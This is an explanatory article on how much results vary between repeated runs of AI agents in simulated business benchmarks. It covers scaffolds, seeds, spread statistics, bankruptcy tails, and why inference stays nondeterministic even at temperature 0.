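# Run-to-run variance and tail outcomes in long-horizon AI agent evaluations

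## What is a long-horizon agent evaluation, and what does it mean to repeat a run?

A long-horizon agent evaluation tests whether an AI system can carry out one task that takes hundreds or thousands of connected steps. In a common form of the test, evaluators give a language model some money and a simulated shop, let it trade for months of simulated time, and count what it has at the end. When they repeat the run several times with the same model and shop, the model may multiply its money in one run and go bankrupt in another.

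A single score from such a test is therefore hard to interpret, because a good result could come from skill at running shops or from luck. To interpret it, readers need to know what the model does in the shop and which parts of the test an evaluator can keep the same between runs.

### How an agent runs a shop

A language model takes in text and produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it cannot carry out an action such as ordering stock by itself. To let it act, developers put it in a loop. The model reads its goal and the history so far, then writes a request for an action. Ordinary software carries out the action and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The actions available to the model are called its tools, and a model in such a loop is called an agent. For example, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses a fairly simple version of this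 loop to have a model run a simulated vending machine.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It has tools for searching the web, reading and sending email, and checking its balance and storeroom. To get stock, it looks up wholesalers, emails one to ask what they sell, and waits, because replies arrive only when a new simulated day begins. Each order must list the products, the quantities, a delivery address and an account to charge, and the goods arrive some days later. The agent then instructs a second agent, which stands in for a human helper, to do the physical chores of carrying the goods to the machine, setting the prices and emptying the cash box.

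Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus the wholesale price of its unsold stock. The successor test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, has the same stake and fee, but a run lasts a simulated year and the score is only the final bank balance.

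None of these steps is hard, but the task is hard because it is long. Its length also means that the record of a run can outgrow what the model can read at once. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, a description of the company's coding agent, defines the context window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, including both input and output. Each tool result uses some of that space. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, an AI agent ran a small, real shop in the company's office. It needed a tool for keeping notes on balances and expected cash flow because the shop's full history would not have fitted in the window.

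Evaluations therefore have to drop part of the agent's history. The Vending-Bench agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, plus whatever it has saved in a scratchpad or one of two databases and later looks up. In *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent runs up to four online stores for a simulated year. When the transcript passes 120,000 tokens, the software deletes the oldest exchanges until it has freed about 60,000. The agent can keep up to 20 notes through these deletions. It knows the rule in advance, but the simulator does not show it old deals again, so by November it may no longer have access to a price it negotiated with a supplier in January unless it wrote the price down.

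The loop, the tools and the rules about memory make up the scaffold, or harness. Two agents with the same model and different scaffolds can differ in what they remember and what actions they can take. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a pair of one model and one scaffold. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a test built around a simulated company, treats changing the scaffold while keeping the same model as a separate experiment. Scores from one model in two scaffolds are therefore scores for two agents, and the difference between them doesn't measure how much either agent varies from run to run.

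### What a repeat holds fixed

A run is one complete attempt, from the opening state to the final score. Anthropic calls this a "trial", and others call it an "episode" or "rollout". To repeat a run, evaluators reset the simulation to the same opening state and start the same model again with the same instructions, tools, scaffold and settings. Run-to-run variance, or spread, is how much the outcomes still differ between these runs.

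Some of the spread comes from the model. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, a process called sampling. The agent's first email to a wholesaler may therefore ask for 40 cans in one run and 60 in the next, even though the model, instructions and inbox were the same.

The simulated world can have random events, such as a swing in demand or a late delivery. Evaluators can make these events repeatable by fixing the world seed, the number a program starts from when it generates random numbers. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Fan and colleagues use one seed for every run in E-Commerce Bench, so two runs that take the same actions end the year with exactly the same money. But runs with the same seed can still take different actions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026),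 which puts language-model agents in a simulated market, warns explicitly that its seeds control the simulation's random draws but not the model's sampling. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) gives the same caveat for a trading simulation, where the seed fixes the starting conditions and the order in which agents act. The same events can also affect runs differently, since a surge in demand that reaches every run on the same day helps only the shops that have stock.

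Simulated people also add variation. In Vending-Bench, another language model, GPT-4o, writes the wholesalers' emails from facts that the software finds online, so the same question can get a different answer the second time. In *Memphis* (2026), a single language model plays the workers, the shops and the whole city around the agent, and it fills gaps in the story differently each time. In one early trial, the model wrote that the workers couldn't find a delivery address without the internet, and 14 finished lamps never arrived. *Memphis* addresses this with a file of facts that the model has to follow, prepared before each trial and drawn afresh for each seed.

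Fan and colleagues go further and split every supplier into a rule-based program, which sets each price and decides whether to accept an offer, and a language model, which only puts the decision into words. The wording still varies from run to run, and the delivery times that suppliers advertise can too, because the seed does not cover them. Fan and colleagues conclude that a difference in outcome comes from the agent's policy and not from chance. This is right, or nearly right, about chance in the market, but the agent's own sampling is also random, and repeated runs under one seed are meant to measure that randomness.

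An evaluator also has to choose whether to keep the simulated world the same across runs. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a simulated cross-border trading shop, runs each model ten times on one world seed. *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), a supply chain in which four agents each manage one company, repeats runs with identical instructions, seeds and settings. *KiranaBench* (2026), a simulated neighbourhood shop, instead puts each model through a month of trading on three different seeds.

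Repeating runs in one world shows how much an agent's results vary in that market. Changing the world shows how the agent copes with other markets, but with only one run on each seed, nobody can tell whether a bad result came from market conditions or from run-to-run variation. Separating the two takes several runs on each of several seeds, which costs more. Pan and colleagues did ten runs in one world, and they treat performance in other market conditions as a separate question that those runs leave open.

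Amar adds that failed requests to a model should not count as decisions. A request can fail because of a rate limit or because the model uses up its whole output allowance without giving an answer. If the simulator treats the missing answer as an order for zero units, the run contains a business decision that no agent made, and a repeat partly measures server reliability. Amar's software now logs failed calls separately from decisions, and the cleanest of Amar's comparisons uses only games in which every call went through.

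### Describing a handful of runs

Suppose an agent runs the vending business five times, each time with a stake of $500, and ends with these balances (the figures are invented):

$0, $400, $1,800, $2,300, $8,000

The mean is the sum of the results divided by the number of runs, here $2,500. Only one of the five runs did better than that. The median is the middle result when the runs are sorted from lowest to highest, here $1,800. One exceptional run can affect the mean much more than the median. If the best run had ended at $3,000 instead of $8,000, the mean would have dropped to $1,500 and the median would not have changed.

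The standard deviation describes how far a single run typically lies from the mean. To calculate it, take each run's distance from the mean, square it, add up the squares, divide by one less than the number of runs, and take the square root:

√[(2,500² + 2,100² + 700² + 200² + 5,500²) / 4] ≈ $3,219

Nearly three quarters of the sum under the square root comes from the $8,000 run, so a large standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean that an agent often does badly. Another common convention divides by five instead of four, which gives about $2,879. The choice would hardly matter with hundreds of runs, but with five it changes the result by more than a tenth. The standard error is a different quantity, which measures the uncertainty of the mean and shrinks as evaluators add runs.

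The five runs are a small sample from the distribution of outcomes, meaning all the results this agent could produce in this shop and how often it would produce each. The far ends of the distribution are its tails. The bankrupt run lies toward the bad tail and the $8,000 run toward the good one, but five runs reveal little about either tail. An agent that goes bankrupt one time in five could have produced these results, and so could one that goes bankrupt one time in fifteen.

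### One long task against many short ones

Most published agent scores come from a different kind of test. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks. In each, the agent has to fix a reported problem in a real Python project, and automated tests check whether the fix works. According to Bjarnason and colleagues, researchers usually run the agent once on each task and report the share it solved.

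Luck enters every one of those 500 attempts, but most of it cancels out before anyone sees a score. Say the agent solves task *i* with probability *pᵢ*, and that its luck on one task has no bearing on its luck on another. If evaluators ran the whole benchmark again and again, the standard deviation of the score would be

√[Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)] / *N*

where *N* is the number of tasks. In the worst case every task is a coin flip, with *pᵢ* = 0.5, and for 500 tasks the formula gives about 2.2 percentage points. If half the tasks are coin flips and the agent is certain to pass or certain to fail the rest, it gives about 1.6 points. For a test that consists of a single coin-flip task it gives 50 points.

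In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls this variation prediction noise, which arises when a model gives different answers to the same question. Wang separates it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning the same 500 tasks reveals only prediction noise. Its effect on the average score shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, though the agent may be as erratic as before on any single task. The averaging works only to the extent that the random variation is independent across tasks, so the effect of a server fault that hits fifty tasks at once will not cancel out.

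A simulated year in business counts as one observation (*N* = 1), even though it contains thousands of decisions, because each decision starts from the cash and stock that the earlier ones left behind. Pan and colleagues give this dependence as the reason why outcomes vary so much over a long horizon, since small differences between runs can build up before any scoring takes place. Splitting the year into 365 daily profits would not produce 365 independent observations, because a shop with empty shelves on Monday probably has empty shelves on Tuesday. The whole year is scored with one number, which in E-Commerce Bench is the agent's final assets divided by its initial stake of ¥100,000.

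A score measured in money also has a different range from a pass rate. A coding score must fall between 0 and 100%, which limits how far apart two passes through the benchmark can land. A shop that pays for its stock in advance can lose little more than it has, but its profit has no fixed ceiling, so one very profitable run can pull the mean well above what the agent usually achieves.

Evaluators could also average out the luck in simulated years if they ran 500 of them. Most runs of the original Vending-Bench used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time, so 500 runs would use about 12.5 billion tokens per model. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Fan and colleagues also used five runs, which they call a small sample, and Pan and colleagues used ten.

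## How far apart do runs of the same model end?

In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson tested nine models in the original Vending-Bench and found very high variance in all of them. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest mean net worth, $2,217.93, after starting each run with $500. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

Only three of Sonnet's five runs increased its net worth. The other two must have ended between $476 and $500, so the three successful runs averaged about $3,375, roughly 50% more than the published mean. OpenAI's o3-mini had a much lower mean, $906.86, but it increased its net worth in four of its five runs.

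Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash was more extreme. Four of its five runs failed within days without selling anything, though its mean of $571.85 could be mistaken for a small, steady profit. For the mean to be that high, the one successful run must have ended with between $860 and $955.

An agent that stopped trading in this test, often after a mistake about whether a delivery had arrived, lost only the $2 daily fee, so a run could fail completely and still end with most of its stake. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean net worth matches its minimum to the cent, and its mean and minimum units sold are also the same, which suggests that its row in the results covers one run instead of five.

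### From failed runs to smaller profits

By late September 2026, the leading models no longer failed outright in Vending-Bench 2. The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with three newer results from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The leaderboard figures are averages over five runs, and the newer ones are averages over six, reported without a ±.

| Model | Mean final balance | ± |
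|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $1,181 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $1,338 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | not given |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | $1,604 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $1,084 |
| GLM-5.3 | $8,164 | $787 |

The ± has no label on the leaderboard, so it could be a standard deviation or a standard error. If the $1,074 is a standard error, the standard deviation across the five runs is about $2,400.

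Even so, the figures rule out a loss in any of these runs. No number in a set of five can lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, so even if the ± is a standard error, which is the less favourable reading, GPT-6 Astra's worst run ended above $10,700. The same calculation for all ten models with a published ± gives a lowest possible result of about $1,500, for GPT-5.5, which is three times the stake. The spread among the leaders of late 2026 came from differences in profit, whereas in early 2025 it came largely from runs that failed.

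The two versions of the test differ in length, scoring and difficulty, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better models. It also covers only the top of the leaderboard. Farther down, Grok 4.3 finished with an average of $35.

### Ten runs in one market

Pan and colleagues ran 15 models ten times each in Business Arena and published the standard deviations. Each agent starts with $80,000 and runs a cross-border wholesale shop for 30 simulated days. It competes with 60 scripted sellers and has more than 60 tools for tasks such as finding suppliers, setting prices, buying advertising and applying for permits.

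The score is final net worth, with unsold stock counted at 85% of its cost. Fixed overhead is $200 a day, so an agent that bought nothing would finish with about $74,000. Six of the 15 models averaged less than that.

The table shows seven of the models. The fourth column gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean and measures relative spread.

| Model | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Runs that kept the stake |
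|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $188,488 | $66,641 | 35% | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $168,867 | $47,185 | 28% | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $164,204 | $34,141 | 21% | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | $117,481 | $18,816 | 16% | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $93,946 | $36,729 | 39% | 4 of 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $40,804 | $46,130 | 113% | 1 of 10 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | $20,856 | $27,897 | 134% | 0 of 10 |

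Across all 15 models, 51% of runs lost money, and only four models avoided a loss in every run. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean result but lost money in at least one run. Its mean was about $20,000 higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but its runs typically differed from its own mean by more than three times that amount.

A model can also make a profit on average but lose money in most of its runs. Claude Opus 4.8 made almost $14,000 on average but lost money in six of ten runs. Qwen 3.8 Max made about $9,400 on average but lost money in seven. Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same mean as Opus 4.8 but avoided a loss in six runs, compared with four for Opus 4.8. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost about half its stake on average, yet one of its runs ended with at least $80,000.

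All 150 runs shared one world seed, so no run had a better market than another. Pan and colleagues attribute about 35% of the total variation in scores to differences between runs of the same model.

### When some runs end in bankruptcy

Some strong models went bankrupt in E-Commerce Bench, where a run lasts a simulated year instead of Business Arena's 30 days. Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each, starting each run with ¥100,000. A run ends early in bankruptcy if the bank balance is negative on ten consecutive days. Ten of the 90 runs went bankrupt, all from four models, and these runs still count towards the mean.

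| Model | Mean final assets | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | ¥1,431,000 | ¥314,000 | 22% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | ¥805,000 | ¥188,000 | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | ¥702,000 | ¥689,000 | 98% | 2 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | ¥498,000 | ¥231,000 | 46% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | ¥416,000 | ¥111,000 | 27% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | ¥258,000 | ¥266,000 | 103% | 2 of 5 |
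| Gemini 3.1 Pro | ¥130,000 | ¥130,000 | 100% | 2 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | ¥70,000 | ¥14,000 | 20% | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | ¥1,100 | ¥11,000 | 1,000% | 4 of 5 |

GPT-5.5 had the third-highest mean of the 18 models, but two of its five runs were bankrupt by day 17, before the shop had received any revenue. If those two runs ended with roughly nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.17 million, and most of GPT-5.5's standard deviation comes from the difference between the two groups.

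A model can also vary widely without going bankrupt. Qwen3.7-Max finished its best year with ¥358,790 and its worst with ¥6,290. The worst result was lower than any from Qwen3.6-Plus, an older model that is weaker on average.

Kimi K2.6 had the smallest relative spread, at 20%, because it lost money consistently. Its mean was ¥70,000 and its standard deviation ¥14,000, so none of its five runs can have ended above ¥98,000, which is below the stake. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about as predictably, so relative spread alone cannot distinguish consistent failure from consistent success.

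In some tests, nearly all the spread between runs comes from whether the company survives or goes bankrupt. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (Han, Qian et al., 2026) introduced EnterpriseArena, in which an agent manages the finances of a consumer lending company for 132 simulated months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month the agent can close the books, try to raise money, or do nothing. If cash falls below zero, the run ends with a score of zero, however well the company had done until then. Only 16% of the runs by 11 models survived to the end.

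GLM-5 scored $29.2 million on average, with a standard deviation of $65.2 million and a survival rate of 20%. That is one survivor in five runs. If the surviving run scored *X* and the other four scored zero, the mean and standard deviation are

mean = *X* / 5

standard deviation = √[((4*X*/5)² + 4(*X*/5)²) / 4] = *X* / √5

The ratio of the standard deviation to the mean is √5, or about 224%, whatever *X* is. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3.5-397B and Llama-3-8B also had one survivor in five, so they have the same ratio. For these models, the standard deviation gives no information beyond the mean and the survival rate. The formula is more useful for recovering the surviving run's score, which was about $146 million for GLM-5 and $100 million for Claude Haiku 4.5.

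Han and colleagues describe their results as averages over five runs, but they report a 50% survival rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which five runs cannot produce. By the formula, Gemini's mean of $26.1 million and standard deviation of $36.8 million fit two runs, one of which survived.

The small Qwen3.5-9B was the best model in EnterpriseArena. It survived four of its five runs and averaged $78.8 million across all five, with a standard deviation of $44.7 million. Since the failed run scored zero, the four surviving runs must have averaged about $98.5 million. By a calculation like the one above, that single zero accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation.

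These results reflect luck in the simulated economy as well as the agent's own randomness. Han and colleagues drew new random disturbances for every run. Whether a fundraising attempt succeeded, how much of the requested amount arrived and how many months it took also depended on chance. Two senior finance professionals played the same simulation, and both survived, with a mean score of $152.2 million. Survival was therefore possible under at least two sets of random events, but two players are too few to show how often a skilled person would fail.

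### Changing the rivals or the scaffold

An agent in a shared market is also exposed to randomness in its competitors' behavior. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight companies in one market for 500 simulated days, each with $500,000 in cash and a different agent in charge. The agents came from a pool of eight language models and one fixed set of rules, and each line-up left one out. All nine line-ups ran on three world seeds, which gave 27 markets, with 24 results for each agent.

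The score is a company's final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus the value of what it started with. GPT-6 Astra gained about $117,000 on average and GPT-5.6 Sol about $98,000, and neither went bankrupt in any run. Qwen 3.8 Max, the only other agent with a positive average, gained about $8,000. At the other end, Doubao Seed 1.8 lost about $435,000 on average and went bankrupt in nine of its 24 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each went bankrupt in three runs, and DeepSeek V4 Flash in one.

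Of the 216 companies, 16 went bankrupt, but 145 finished with less money than they started with. Gemini 3.8 Flash never went bankrupt but lost about $120,000 on average.

The 24 results for one agent differ in rivals and world seeds as well as in sampling, so the bankruptcy rates don't measure run-to-run variance alone. Yan and colleagues came closer to isolating it when they repeated all nine line-ups twice more on one of the seeds. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made a profit on average in all three rounds. Qwen 3.8 Max's average switched between profit and loss, even though each round averaged its results over eight line-ups. Its small profit in the main results may therefore be luck. The differences between rounds didn't come only from Qwen's own sampling, because the seven other agents in each market, most of them language models, also made different choices each time.

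The scaffold can change the spread as well as the mean. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), eight models ran an online shop for a simulated year, starting with 2,000 yuan in cash and a deposit of 1,000 yuan. Each model completed three runs in each of two scaffolds, 48 runs in total. ReAct is a minimal loop with the shop's own tools, while Hermes adds code execution, planning, memory and reusable written procedures.

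GPT-5.6 Sol had the smallest relative spread in ReAct, at 3.3%. The smallest in Hermes was 10.0%, for Claude Opus 4.8, so GPT-5.6 Sol's relative spread there must have been at least three times as large as in ReAct. Its mean was also higher in Hermes, at 52,930 yuan compared with 40,890 in ReAct.

Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes had the highest mean of all 16 combinations, 59,460 yuan, with a relative spread of 55.1%, or a standard deviation of about 32,800 yuan. In ReAct, the same model averaged only 20,660 yuan. The Hermes mean was 6,500 yuan higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in Hermes and 18,600 yuan higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's in ReAct, so someone choosing between these leading combinations would have to weigh the higher mean against the wider range of outcomes.

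### Do stronger models vary less?

In Business Arena, models with higher means usually had smaller relative spreads. The rank correlation between the 15 models' means and their relative spreads is about −0.88, on a scale from −1 (one ranking is the reverse of the other) through 0 (the rankings are unrelated) to 1 (the rankings are identical).

Much of this comes from dividing by the mean. The highest mean is nine times the lowest, while the largest standard deviation is only 3.5 times the smallest. If all 15 models had the same standard deviation in dollars, the model with the highest mean would still have the lowest relative spread. The stronger models were no steadier in dollars, and models with higher means tended weakly to have larger standard deviations (rank correlation of about 0.29).

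The better models' average results were further above the break-even point. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar standard deviations, about $34,000 and $37,000, but Fable 5's mean was 2.5 standard deviations above the stake, while Opus 4.8's was only 0.4 above it. This is why Fable 5 kept its stake in all ten runs and Opus 4.8 kept it in four.

E-Commerce Bench gives weaker support to the idea that strong models are steadier. The rank correlation between mean and relative spread is about −0.4. The main exceptions are GPT-5.5, which had a high mean but several bankruptcies, and Kimi K2.6, which lost money very consistently. Measured in yuan, the spread grew with the mean, with a rank correlation of about 0.76. The top of the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard shows no obvious trend. Among the ten models with a published ± figure, Claude Opus 5, near the top, has the largest relative to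 its mean, and GPT-5.6 Terra has the smallest, with an average of $7,343 ± $373.

In all of these comparisons, a strong model is one that earned a lot in the same test. That is partly circular, because a bankruptcy both lowers a model's mean and raises its spread. Comparing an older model with a newer one from the same developer avoids some of this problem. Four such pairs appear in both Business Arena and E-Commerce Bench, and the newer model had the higher mean in all eight comparisons. The table shows how relative spread changed.

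| Older and newer model | Business Arena | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 16% → 28% | 98% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.8 | 34% → 39% | 103% → 46% |
| Kimi K2.6 → Kimi K3 | 52% → 38% | 20% → 42% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max → Qwen 3.8 Max | 65% → 57% | 81% → 27% |

Relative spread fell in five of the eight comparisons, but only the Qwen pair's fell in both tests. In Business Arena, the newer model in all four pairs had a larger standard deviation in dollars. Better models thus earn more but are not reliably more consistent.

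A model that is steady in one simulated business may be erratic in another. GPT-5.5 had the smallest relative spread in Business Arena but went bankrupt in two of its five runs in E-Commerce Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest mean in Business Arena, but in E-Commerce Bench it came fourteenth out of 18 and also went bankrupt twice. Across the twelve models that took part in both tests, the rank correlation between relative spreads is close to zero. This count excludes GLM 5.2, which Fan and colleagues ran at two settings.

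Five runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so there could be a real connection that these results don't show. But the results don't support treating steadiness as a fixed trait of a model that a single benchmark can measure.

Model size didn't predict survival either, at least in EnterpriseArena. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), survived four of its five runs, while the related Qwen3.5-397B, with 397 billion, survived only one. Han and colleagues found that the larger model made many forecasts, but it never closed its books and it delayed raising money until its cash was almost gone.

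### Why spreads from different tests are hard to compare

The meaning of a 20% relative spread depends on what the test's score counts. Business Arena's net worth includes the $80,000 every agent starts with. If the score were profit, the standard deviations would stay the same and the means would be $80,000 lower. GPT-5.5's relative spread would rise from 16% to 50%, and Claude Opus 4.8's from 39% to 263%. CEO Arena already subtracts the starting value, which leaves most agents with a negative mean, so relative spread has no useful interpretation for them.

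The tests also score failure differently. An agent that gives up early in Vending-Bench keeps most of its starting money, while one that runs out of cash in EnterpriseArena scores zero even if it failed in the last month. The same mistake can therefore add a little to the spread in one simulation and account for most of it in another. The length of the simulation also affects the spread, because a successful shop has much more time to grow in a simulated year than in 30 days.

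The benchmarks also differ in what changed between runs. Business Arena and E-Commerce Bench kept the world fixed, EnterpriseArena redrew its random events each time, and CEO Arena changed the rivals and the seeds. Model settings also differed. Pan and colleagues gave every model its maximum reasoning effort, while Fan and colleagues mostly kept each provider's defaults but ran one model, GLM 5.2, at two levels of effort. It averaged ¥301,000 at "high" and only ¥115,000 at "max", so the same model name in two tables may refer to agents that behave quite differently.

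A standard deviation from a few runs is a rough estimate. If results followed a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation would span about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value with ten runs, 0.6 to 2.9 times with five, and 0.5 to 6.3 times with three. Results that include bankruptcies don't follow a bell curve, so these ranges are only a guide.

The largest contrast in Business Arena holds up under this test. The interval is about $13,000 to $34,000 for GPT-5.5 and about $46,000 to $122,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the two don't overlap. The results from MerchantBench are much less certain. GPT-5.6 Sol's relative spread of 3.3% in ReAct comes from three runs, and the true figure could be as high as 21%.

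## Why do two runs with identical settings differ at all?

Two runs of the same agent in the same shop begin with the same instructions. The first difference between them can come from the model's sampling, rounding on the server, variation in simulated people's replies, random events in the simulated world, failed requests, or unannounced changes by the model's provider. From then on, the model reads a different history in each run.

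### Sampling

In sampling, the software draws each token at random, using probabilities it calculates from the model's score, or logit, for every possible token. Before calculating these probabilities, it divides every logit by the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is.

Suppose an agent is choosing how many cans to order, and the only candidate tokens are "40", with a logit of 2, and "60", with a logit of 1. The agent orders 40 cans with 73% probability at temperature 1 and 88% probability at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0, the software skips random sampling and always picks "40", the token with the higher logit.

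Business simulations often leave random sampling on. In E-Commerce Bench, Fan and colleagues did not set a temperature, so each model sampled at its provider's default.

Token sampling can be random and still repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models on a server, does this. SGLang computes noise from a seed that the user supplies, adds it to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. The same logits and seed always give the same token, at any temperature, but the logits can change from one run to the next.

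### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

A model can answer the same question in different words even when random sampling is turned off. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which turns off random sampling, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in naming Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

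The cause begins with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the 0.1 disappears when the computer adds it to a far larger number. A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token, so such differences can arise at many points.

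A common explanation is that a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working in parallel, and that they finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this for language models. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU, and every result was identical to the last bit. The order of the additions changes for another reason:

1. A server groups requests from many users into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
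2. The GPU programs that do the sums, called kernels, divide the work differently for different batch sizes. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole list by itself. In a small one, it is faster to split a list among several cores and combine their subtotals.
3. Splitting a list changes the order of the additions, so the logits come out slightly different.
4. Usually the same token still has the highest logit. If two tokens are almost tied, however, the small change can put the other one ahead.
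5. The model then reads that token as part of its history, and the two texts separate.

The same request can therefore get a different answer because of what strangers happened to send at the same moment.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again to a busy server, and compared the two 512-token outputs for each request. The outputs typically matched for hundreds of tokens, and some matched to the end. But after the first differing token, any further agreement ended almost immediately in most pairs. An agent that runs a shop for a simulated year writes far more than 512 tokens, so it will almost certainly reach a near-tie between candidate tokens at some point.

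### What 60,000 coding runs showed

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how these effects change agents' scores. They tested three models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and the larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in each of two scaffolds, both at its recommended temperature and at 0, which makes 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs and 25.58 billion tokens.

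Within each configuration, the best of the ten passes scored between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points higher than the worst. This spread remains even though each pass averages over 500 tasks, which removes most of the random variation. If a new agent beats an old one by two or three points in a single pass, the difference may therefore be due to chance.

The standard deviation between passes was no lower at temperature 0 in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, and it was higher in four. For Qwen3-32B in the simpler scaffold, it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points, though with ten passes a rise of that size could be due to chance.

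Temperature did affect one agent's performance. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks in the simpler scaffold at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both settings. An evaluator who chooses temperature 0 to remove noise may therefore test a weaker agent with just as much noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token to find where they first differed. The first difference always fell within the first 1% of the run. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 moved its median position from the 5th token to the 56th for DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, and from the 9th to the 32nd for Qwen3-32B.

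In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a Python web framework, steps through pages of results. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. At the 94th, one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file, inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the program's syntax and failed. The second searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and solved the task.

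The two runs separated before either had used a tool, so the first difference must have come from the computation of the tokens, not from the coding environment. It is less clear whether the phrase caused the failure, because everything the model wrote afterwards differed too. To find out, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each version of the 94th token and compare the success rates.

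An early split does not always change the outcome. Devstral-2's runs also separated within the first 1%, but in the simpler scaffold it solved about 49% of the tasks five times out of five. Many different sequences of steps can lead to a correct repair.

### What identical outputs cost

If a changing order of additions causes the problem, a fixed order should solve it. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. But a test workload that took 26 seconds on the ordinary server took 55 seconds with the new kernels, and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS reduced the average slowdown in SGLang to about 34%, and recommends its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

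One user's need for identical outputs can also slow down everyone else. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests together at 931 tokens per second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to about 415 tokens per second.

Their alternative lets the server write tokens in the usual fast way, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size, where the order of additions never changes. The server keeps the tokens that match, and at a mismatch it goes back to the last matching token and continues from there. More than half of the requests never had to go back, and requests that don't need determinism skip the check. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the batches to repeatable sizes, so the server can keep most of its faster kernels.

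By September 2026, SGLang and vLLM, another program for running models, offered deterministic modes, but these did not always work. *Vosti* (Qin, Du et al., 2026) compared the logits bit by bit while varying how the server did its work. Three of the four deterministic configurations produced identical logits in every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every category of test with Gemma 3 4B.

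One category was whether the server had stored its earlier work on a text or had to compute it again. This matters especially for agents, which send much of the same history to the model at every step. Qin and colleagues built their own server, which passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. It runs on a single GPU, and its guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, numerical precision or compiler version.

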